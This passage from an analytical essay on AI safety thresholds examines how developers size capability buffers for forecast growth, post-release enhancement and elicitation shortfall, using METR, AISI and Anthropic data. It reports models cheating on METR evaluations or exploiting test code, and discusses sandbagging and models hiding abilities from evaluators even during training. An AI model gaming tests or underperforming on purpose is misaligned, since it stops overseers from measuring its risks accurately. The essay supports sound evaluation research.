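The argument for a single judgement weakens as models approach the threshold and the buffer matters more. When a model is two doublings from the threshold, a shortfall of half a doubling leaves plenty of room, but a shortfall of two leaves none. The exchange is now two years old, and Anthropic no longer describes its models as far from the threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly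 difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Testing more often

Frequent testing avoids one of the hardest forecasts. A developer that assesses its models twice a year has to predict six months of growth, while one that tests every month only has to predict one. Anthropic gives a convenient example when it defines its automated-research threshold. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9x, and doubling the rate of progress would mean about 81x. At a steady pace, the growth between tests would be:

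| Time between tests | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3x (1.6 doublings) | 9x (3.2 doublings) |
| Three months | 1.7x (0.8 doublings) | 3x (1.6 doublings) |
| One month | 1.2x (0.3 doublings) | 1.4x (0.5 doublings) |

A developer that tests twice as often halves its growth allowance, measured in doublings. But if progress doubles in speed, the developer has to test twice as often to keep the same allowance. Anthropic now expects progress to speed up this much, so a six-month testing cycle that once needed room for 3x growth could need room for 9x.

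Anthropic's policy includes off-cycle updates, a form of extra testing between Risk Reports. When the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of that model. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

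However, the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be some time after staff begin using the model. The deadline covers publication and does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company admitted in its November filings that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in its own model development and might miss one again. If Anthropic took two months to notice an acceleration and then used the full 30 days, the total would be three months of growth.

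The EU Code's lighter tests at trigger points serve a similar purpose. Signatories may automate them and use the results to decide whether they need a broader assessment. Samwald and colleagues exempt them from the Code's appendix on evaluation standards, including its requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. Signatories can therefore measure growth more often, but with tests that may have a larger elicitation shortfall. The Code still requires signatories to include a safety margin, so the tests do not replace a buffer.

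Repeating a test with the same weak prompts repeats the shortfall. Testing more often may make the shortfall worse, as Anthropic found when its three-month deadline rushed its evaluators.

Repeating tests helps with benchmark noise only if the errors are independent. Suppose an evaluation has about a one-in-four chance of missing a model that should set off the alarm. Two independent evaluations would both miss it about one time in sixteen, but the gain largely disappears if evaluators reuse the same unrepresentative tasks. More tests also produce more false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, a year of monthly tests has about a 46% chance of producing at least one.

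Saturation also limits frequent testing. A company can run only quick tests every month, and Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests in biology. The laboratory trials that might settle whether a model is dangerous take too long to keep up with new models. Frequent testing is therefore most useful in areas where a quick test can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

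A developer can also slow the growth itself. Mathur reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards, and that it is assessing the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. But pausing training doesn't stop users from finding better ways to use the models they already have.

### Watching models after release

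Monitoring is the natural remedy for post-release enhancement. Under the EU Code, signatories gather information on what a released model can do. Suggested methods include bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Each of these measures could reveal a new tool or prompting method that makes the model more dangerous. They could also reveal that the developer's earlier elicitation fell short, if an outsider gets far more out of the model than the developer's own evaluators did.

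Monitoring replaces part of the buffer only if the developer can act on the findings before someone causes serious harm. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten filters, restrict access or withdraw the model, and the Code calls for such steps if the risk is no longer acceptable. The post-release allowance then has to cover only the gains that could arrive between the discovery of a new technique and the developer's response, which could be days or weeks, rather than gains over the model's whole life.

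More frequent testing does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall existing copies, see how people use them on their own computers, or stop people from fine-tuning away the safeguards. The same is true of stolen weights. Testing the next model more often does not make the released one safer, so the developer has to set the post-release allowance once, before release, and make it large enough for every improvement that people might find while copies remain in use.

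The Code partly allows for this, since Samwald and colleagues list initially withholding a model's weights from public download as an example of a safety measure. They also exempt any model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights are public. So if a developer underestimates an open model's capabilities, the mistake could also reduce how well other companies must protect their models against theft.

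## Sizing the allowance for growth between assessments

Growth is probably the easiest of the four allowances to size from public data, because METR has published comparable scores for new models since March 2025. A developer can work out how much capability will accumulate before the next assessment and then add room for the forecast to be wrong:

$$G = \frac{\Delta}{D} + k\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

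*G* is the allowance in doublings, Δ is the time until the next assessment and *D* is the doubling time. The last term covers forecast error, where *s* is the standard deviation of the developer's past forecast errors, *n* is the number of those errors on record, and *k* is a multiplier that grows as the developer accepts less risk. If the record is long and the errors are normally distributed, a *k* of 1.645 leaves a one-in-twenty chance that growth exceeds the allowance.

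The time Δ should run from the day evaluators test one model to the day they have results for the next. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If capability doubles every 89 days, a two-week evaluation adds about 0.16 doublings.

### How fast time horizons have doubled

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave METR's first estimate. The team collected 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on them. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3 was well above the line, which the team took as a possible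 sign that growth had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time was 196 days measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it depends heavily on the starting year. It also depends on the tasks, as the old set had given 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress over the same period look faster.

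The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because in March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates from METR's results that the horizon at 80% success has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included.

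Over six months, these rates give very different allowances, even before any term for forecast error:

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 0.9 doublings (1.8x) |
| AISI's reading of METR's data, since late 2024 | About four months | 1.5 doublings (2.8x) |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 doublings (4.2x) |

METR's series has been hard to extend since the spring of 2026. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as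 failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. These figures are 4.6 doublings apart, more than twice the largest six-month growth in the table, and METR considered neither robust. A developer that sizes a growth allowance from this series today is therefore using a rate that nobody has been able to check for several months.

It is also unclear whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated how difficult each task is for AI models. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so models crossed this easier range between 2023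 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore have required less progress than later doublings. But horizons kept rising quickly afterwards, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

They name the Epoch Capabilities Index as the main alternative. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so it does not depend on a single set of software tasks. However, the score is not tied to any outside quantity such as human working time, so a developer would still have to decide how many points separate its model from a threshold.

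Effective compute, the unit that companies chose for their buffers, is harder to track from outside. Kwa and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis which found that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Compute that triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, doubles only about every 7.6 months. Over six months, the first rate gives about 1.8 doublings and the second about 0.8, before any gains from better algorithms. A developer can use its own compute plans instead of an industry trend, but it has no such plan for algorithmic efficiency.

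### A buffer set in early 2025

Suppose a developer read Kwa and colleagues' paper when it came out in March 2025 and made an allowance for six months of growth. At 207 days per doubling, it would have allowed 0.9 doublings. A more cautious developer might have used 166 days, the fast end of the confidence interval, and allowed 1.1.

Both allowances would have failed between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and that of GPT-5 less than six months later. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 56 minutes to 138, a gain of 1.3 doublings. On the revised tasks, it rose from 60 minutes to 214, or 1.8 doublings.

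The gap widened over a longer period. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons rose about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, in the nine months after the paper. The old trend would have given 1.3 doublings, and the fast end of its confidence interval would have given 1.7.

Kwa and colleagues had already estimated a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024. That gives 1.3 doublings in six months, which would have been about right for GPT-5 on the original tasks. They had little confidence in the estimate because it came from so few models. This is a common difficulty with growth data, since recent models are the best evidence of the current rate but there are never many of them.

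CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* noted the same pattern as it developed. Four models in a row (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) were one to three months ahead of the seven-month curve. Three months is only 0.4 doublings at that rate, so each miss looked small on its own, but random scatter would have put some of the models behind the curve. When every error falls on the same side, the growth rate is probably wrong, and the developer should change *D* as well as widen the error term.

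### Why the next model is harder to forecast than the trend

The confidence interval of 166 to 240 days describes how precisely Kwa and colleagues estimated the average growth rate. To estimate how capable its next model could be, the developer needs a prediction interval, which allows for that model falling above or below the trend, as earlier ones did.

If a developer has *n* past forecast errors with a standard deviation of *s*, the uncertainty in the average error is *s*/√*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The uncertainty in the next error is *s*√(1 + 1/*n*), which never falls below *s*. More data therefore improve the estimate of the trend, but the next model can still deviate from it by about as much as past models did.

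The table uses METR's scores to roughly compare four steps between successive models from the same company with what a four-month doubling time would have predicted. The figures are in doublings.

| Step | Days between releases | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.93 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | 0.85 | 0.24 | −0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 186 | 1.53 | 1.66 | +0.13 |
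| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 0.60 | 1.17 | +0.57 |

The average difference is almost exactly zero, so four months looks like a good estimate of the rate. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.49 doublings. Because there are only four differences, the multiplier *k* for a one-in-twenty risk is 2.35 instead of 1.645. The upper limit on the average error is then about 0.6 doublings, and the upper limit on the next error is 1.3.

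For a six-month gap, the allowance would be 1.5 doublings of expected growth plus 1.3 for forecast error. That comes to 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven. If the developer had a long record with the same scatter, the error term would fall to 0.8 and the total to 2.3, or a factor of about five.

Four steps are far too few to rely on. The four-month rate also comes partly from these same models, so a forecast made beforehand would probably have missed by more. The scores come from two versions of METR's tasks, and each difference includes random error in both scores, which the allowance for benchmark noise should already cover. The clearest case is Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR measured at 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone. Using the lower figure would cut the last step in the table from 1.17 doublings to about 0.4.

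Forecasters in other fields calibrate their error terms in much the same way. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026), a paper on predicting life expectancy, uses a forecasting method's errors on held-out data. It subtracts the method's typical bias at each forecast horizon, then lets the remaining uncertainty grow with the square root of the horizon, which is how uncertainty accumulates if each period adds an independent error.

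If AI growth behaves like this, shortening the gap between assessments reduces the allowance less than the trend alone suggests. Going from six months to three months halves the expected growth, from 1.5 doublings to 0.75, but cuts the error term only from 1.3 to 0.9, so the whole allowance falls by about 40%.

### METR's own forecasts

METR has already published something close to a growth allowance. In November 2025, it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the next six months. It focused on whether they could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and defend resources to survive independently of human control.

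METR randomly resampled its data many times, and each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different current time horizon. METR projected each time horizon forward at the matching growth rate and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. It started the projections 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before release. At a four-month doubling time, those 60 days add half a doubling.

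The model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, 2.3 doublings higher. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and judged that a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of both dangerous abilities, partly because models do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. So METR compared a measurement plus an allowance with a level of danger, as a capability buffer requires. But the 2.3 doublings cover random error in the current score as well as growth, so they would be too large an allowance for growth alone.

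The bound appears to have held for OpenAI. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart on 10 April 2026. According to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which is labelled as AI-generated, the model's horizon is 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes. Even 13 hours is just inside the bound. The 5.7-hour figure amounts to 1.1 doublings since November, less than half of what METR had allowed.

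An upper bound meant to be exceeded one time in forty will usually hold, and a bound that was much too loose would have passed the same test. METR acknowledged that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. It would need to check dozens of projections against outcomes to find out whether its bounds are the right size.

The bound also applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the bound in February 2026, two months early, and Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure in May. A developer that used OpenAI's history to predict its own next model could have underestimated that model, particularly if the developer was catching up with the leader and so improving faster than the frontier.

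### Cyber and biology

Most thresholds describe dangerous abilities rather than software tasks. Cyber attacks have a separate series of measurements, and its estimated growth rate has been revised repeatedly. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks with a fixed budget of text they can process, and estimates the length of task they complete 80% of the time. It put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. This revision raised the expected growth over a six-month gap from 0.75 doublings to 1.3.

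AISI checked whether the newer estimate depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the trend. The check covered only models already in the data, so it couldn't show whether later models would follow the trend. AISI doesn't yet know whether these two are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

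It may not be able to find out with the same tasks, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The fixed budget also understates what the models can do. AISI keeps the budget fixed so that scores remain comparable over time, which helps in measuring growth but makes the scores less useful for measuring how close a model is to a threshold.

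There is much less evidence for biology. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were doubling every two to six months in software, competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Taken at face value, this range implies one to three doublings in six months, or 2x to 8x growth. However, a model that gets better at answering science questions has not necessarily become better at helping someone grow a pathogen.

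Estimating a growth rate requires at least two comparable measurements, which are hard to get in biology because the quick tests are saturated and the laboratory trials are slow. A developer could borrow a growth rate from software or cyber, but it would need a reason to think biology follows the same path. It would also need a larger error term, because the scatter in software scores does not measure how far biology diverges from software.

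### Jumps and early releases

An error term sized from past scatter is reliable only if future surprises resemble past ones. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that its horizon on the same tasks is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturates the tasks, but even its low end is about twice the forecast for 2028, and Astra was released more than a year before then.

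The growth rate had looked stable. The headline doubling time in *Think Fast* hardly depended on any one model, though it ranged from 246 to 387 days across kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues had warned about the same weakness in their own forecasts. Their published intervals leave out future changes in the trend. Most of their uncertainty came from those changes and from doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

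Prediction intervals are known to fail when data go through an abrupt transition. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compares forecasting methods on monthly data with such a transition. Intervals from a simpler method contained 66% of actual outcomes one month ahead and 56% six months ahead. Intervals from a method that modelled the transition explicitly contained 80% and 75%. The six-month figures come from only eight forecasts.

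AI developers have an advantage here because they often cause the transition. A company that plans to use ten times as much compute or adopt a new training method can enlarge the allowance before the run starts. METR's November forecast excluded exceptional breakthroughs and unusually large increases in compute. It relied on OpenAI's statement that the model's abilities were in line with its effective compute, and on confidential information from OpenAI about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR also concluded that future forecasts should be defined by inputs, such as calendar time or added compute. An allowance defined this way could lapse automatically if the developer exceeded the planned amount.

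Releases can also come sooner than the planned interval. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists assessments of OpenAI models on 16 April, 7 August and 19 November 2025, each less than four months after the last. Capability can grow a lot even in a short gap, because it rises in steps when new models are ready. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and measured 1.2 doublings higher. A developer that had set aside 0.9 doublings for six months would have exceeded that allowance in about ten weeks.

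The allowance should never be smaller than the largest plausible capability gain between two tested models, however often the developer tests. Evaluators can make these gains smaller by testing partly trained versions, as Anthropic's first policy required. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that they should also keep testing after the first assessment. A later version of the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before, although Anthropic had not announced a new model in between.

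## Sizing the allowance for elicitation shortfall

A developer eventually learns how fast its models grew, because it tests the next one. It never finds out for certain how much its evaluators missed. Let *C*(*m*) be the score that a model reaches on the test date under elicitation method *m*. If the evaluators used method *m*₀, their shortfall is

$$E = \max_{m \in A} C(m) - C(m_0)$$

*A* is the set of everything somebody could have tried that day, including every prompt, tool, scaffold, round of light fine-tuning and level of spending. Methods invented later fall under post-release enhancement.

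Evaluators measure the second term but never observe the first, because even a method that raises the best known score cannot show that no better method exists. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if nobody has found that prompt. Finding such a prompt proves that the model has the ability, but failing to find one proves little. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accordingly treats a provider's capability score as a lower bound and asks providers to publish the elicitation conditions with it.

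The set *A* also needs a limit. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends matching elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. A criminal with $1,000 and public tools can use far fewer methods than a government with a stolen copy of the model. The same test result therefore has a different shortfall for each attacker, so the developer must decide which attacker it is guarding against before sizing the allowance.

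### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can get around the unknown maximum by building a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

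The experiments covered coding, maths, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code, mostly using models with about seven billion parameters. When the models were fine-tuned on good example answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On finding mistakes in code, the score stayed well below what the models reached with the password, however many examples were used.

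Fine-tuning on weaker examples, written by the older model Llama 7B, often left the score far below the password level. This is a problem for testing dangerous abilities, because a model may be better at the task than anyone who could write the examples. When the team had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. That recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

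A developer could use such models to grade its own elicitation team. If *W* is the score of the locked model, *S* the score with the password and *U* the score the team reaches without it, the team recovers this share of the hidden ability:

$$r = \frac{U - W}{S - W}$$

The developer can't calculate the shortfall from *r* alone because it doesn't know how much a real model hides. A team that recovers 90% of the hidden capability misses 2 points if the model hides 20, and 6 points if it hides 60.

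The share is probably also too high because, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes, password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in a toy task, where models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. The auditing games also involved only ten test models and one team of investigators, too few for a strong statistical guarantee. Even a team that unlocked all ten models could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that it would fail on fewer than about 26% of similar models.

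*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes test models that resist both prompting and further training better than earlier ones did. Earlier models were so easy to unlock that success was better evidence of their weakness than of the elicitation method's strength. But training meant to make a hidden ability harder to recover may instead destroy it, so that no method could recover it.

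### Testing the same model in different ways

Two teams can also test the same model separately. If one gets 40% and the other 55%, the first team's shortfall is at least 15 points, while the second team's could be zero or more. Agreement between the teams is reassuring only if they worked independently, because two teams that use the same public techniques may get similar scores that are both far below the maximum.

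Elicitation can make a large difference to scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks, elicitation affected results much more than model version did. However, when METR moved to different evaluation software and enlarged its task set in January 2026, the new time horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This was not a clean test of elicitation, because METR ran both sets of tests and changed the tasks along with the software.

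Starace ran a more controlled experiment on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Five models attempted 139 questions, three times each, with three scaffolds. In the first the model alternated between reasoning and acting, in the second it planned and then acted, and in the third it took separate planner, actor and reviewer roles. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points apart for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds. Developers therefore can't assume that the shortfall will shrink as models improve.

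The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so even the best scaffold fell short of what the models could do. Noise alone produces a gap between the best and worst of three scores, because that gap cannot be negative. If three equally good scaffolds each had an independent error of 3 points in their scores, the best and worst scores would differ by about 5 points on average, nearly as much as the gap for GPT-5.5.

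Comparisons like these are more useful if evaluators run them the same way each time. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks staff to fix a baseline, run a pilot study, check that test answers have not leaked into the tuning material, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The record of failures is especially valuable for sizing an allowance, because a team that records only its successes will overestimate how much the next technique is likely to add.

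AISI also reports that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute (2.3 to 4.3 doublings) would. This gain is relative to a simple query, so the remaining shortfall should be smaller for a developer that has already used good tools and prompts.

### Raising the budget

Evaluators usually cap each attempt at a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They can measure part of their elicitation shortfall by raising this cap. If the score keeps rising as they do, the original score was too low.

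AISI and the security company Irregular tested how the token budget affects success on hacking tasks, as described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In AISI's tests, raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run let models solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million cap cost around $10.

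According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the estimated cyber time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated with the lower cap. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If a developer keeps the same cap, its shortfall will therefore grow with each new model, and the shortfall it measured last year will be out of date.

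McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds outside cyber security. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in which the models learned whether each answer was correct and five in which they did not. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

The table shows how much the average score rose, in percentage points, between the largest budget evaluators normally use and the largest one tested. The last column shows the gain from spending the largest budget on ten shorter attempts instead of one long one, with a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

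| Benchmark | Usual and largest budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
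| HealthBench (clinical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

Results for maths and expert questions vary by more than 10 points either side of their averages. The software gains look tiny because evaluators already use large budgets on those benchmarks. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have had a substantial shortfall.

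The gains from splitting the budget also depend on someone recognising the right answer among the ten. That is easy for an attacker whose program either breaks into a computer or doesn't, but much harder for someone choosing among ten pieces of medical advice.

Evaluators can remove the shortfall they measure this way by using the larger budget in the official test. At around $10 a run, this is often better than holding back two or three doublings of buffer. The allowance then only has to cover the shortfall that remains above the last point on the curve.

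### From a curve to an allowance

If the curve is levelling off, the developer can estimate how much remains. Suppose two successive tenfold increases in the budget add *d*₁ and then *d*₂ points, and each later increase adds the same fraction of the one before. The gains still to come add up to

$$E = \frac{d_2^2}{d_1 - d_2}$$

A model that scores 40%, 52% and 58% at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens gains 12 points and then 6. The formula adds another 6 points, for a ceiling of 64%.

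A two-point error in one score can nearly triple this estimated allowance or cut it to a third. If the last score had been 60% instead of 58%, the formula would have given 16 points, and at 56% it would have given 2. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show that scores rise with budget, but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

The formula fails altogether if the gains don't shrink, as AISI found in cyber. The developer then has to choose the largest budget *B* that an attacker might use. If the time horizon rises by *s* doublings each time the budget doubles, and *x* is the largest budget tested, the allowance is

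$$E = s \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{x}\right)$$

The rise from 2 to 14 hours took 4.3 doublings of the token budget, so *s* is about 0.65. For an attacker willing to use ten times AISI's 50-million cap, the allowance would be about 2.2 doublings. The average run would cost around $100 if costs rise in proportion, which a criminal could easily afford. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which falls as the budget grows, then rises as runs that have already gone wrong waste more tokens. The low point is a reasonable guess at where an attacker who cares about money would stop, but one who cares only about succeeding would keep going.

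It is unclear how often curves level off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a plateau in every release period it examined. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they studied on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of the model levelled off before 100 million tokens, after completing most of the attack.

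A flat curve can also be misleading. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped at 20 million and counted only completed attacks would have seen a flat line at zero and concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. HealthBench shows that a curve can be flat in one direction and steep in another. More tokens in a single attempt added almost nothing, but spreading them across ten attempts added 28 points. (The researchers scored the two comparisons differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

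Sometimes the test itself causes the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the condition without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro before the models ran out of tokens. A scaffold that prompted the models to try different approaches might have raised the curve again.

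Attempts are even harder to extrapolate than tokens. Attacks on AI models that often fail on a single try can almost always succeed when repeated many times, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), so a developer may want to predict success over 1,000 attempts from far fewer. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this is generally impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited tasks. For example, a model might solve one task once in 1,000 tries and never be able to solve another. With 16 attempts at each, it will fail both about 98% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving the first.

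Using published data with 10,000 attempts per problem, Singh and Singh worked out what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could have inferred about the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The highest failure rate consistent with the 16 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. A fitted curve still gives a single number, but only by assuming a particular formula. Narrowing the range takes more attempts per task rather than more tasks. With 64 attempts, the range almost closed for one set of school maths problems but closed less for harder ones.

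### Models that underperform on purpose

All these estimates assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that deliberately holds back also produces a flat curve, but at a lower level. Training it to do better may not reveal its full ability either, since a model that recognises what evaluators are doing could conceal it even during reinforcement learning, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

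Evaluators can study the shortfall that poor prompts and small budgets cause in one model and use it, with caution, to predict the shortfall in the next. They can't predict deliberate underperformance this way, because a model might hide a little or nearly everything, and might do so only on tests it recognises. Ten earlier models that hid nothing are poor evidence about an eleventh that is better at recognising tests. A larger allowance doesn't solve this, because an allowance big enough for the worst case would take up the whole distance to the threshold, and every model would fail.

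If there is evidence that a model is holding back, the developer should instead discard the score. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which counted a model as over the threshold unless staff could show otherwise, would suit this situation. The developer could keep the stronger safeguards until its evaluators had explained the low score and repeated the test.

To find signs of sandbagging, Frontier Model Forum suggests looking for unexpected patterns, such as very different scores on similar tasks, and checking whether the model refused to answer. A drop in score doesn't prove that a model is deliberately underperforming, because AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A model may also be deliberately underperforming even if evaluators find no signs of it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, investigators tried several promising detection methods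 only after they knew which models were underperforming, so the results are weak evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

### How large the shortfall is in each domain

Cyber has the best evidence and the largest measured shortfall. Evaluators who stop at 2.5 million tokens underestimate the best models by about 2.8 doublings of time horizon, more than twice the 1.3 doublings of growth that AISI's trend implies over six months. At 50 million tokens, the remaining shortfall depends on the attacker's budget. For a tenfold increase in budget, 2.2 doublings is a rough upper estimate because the gains may shrink. These figures apply to attack, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that defensive security tasks scale differently with spending.

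In software, the shortfall is about 1 point or less for evaluators who already use generous budgets and 29 points for those who make little effort, although the 29-point figure comes from an old model. For advanced maths and expert questions, the usual budgets understate scores by about 12 points, though the maths result rests on only twelve problems. On general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold changed scores by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

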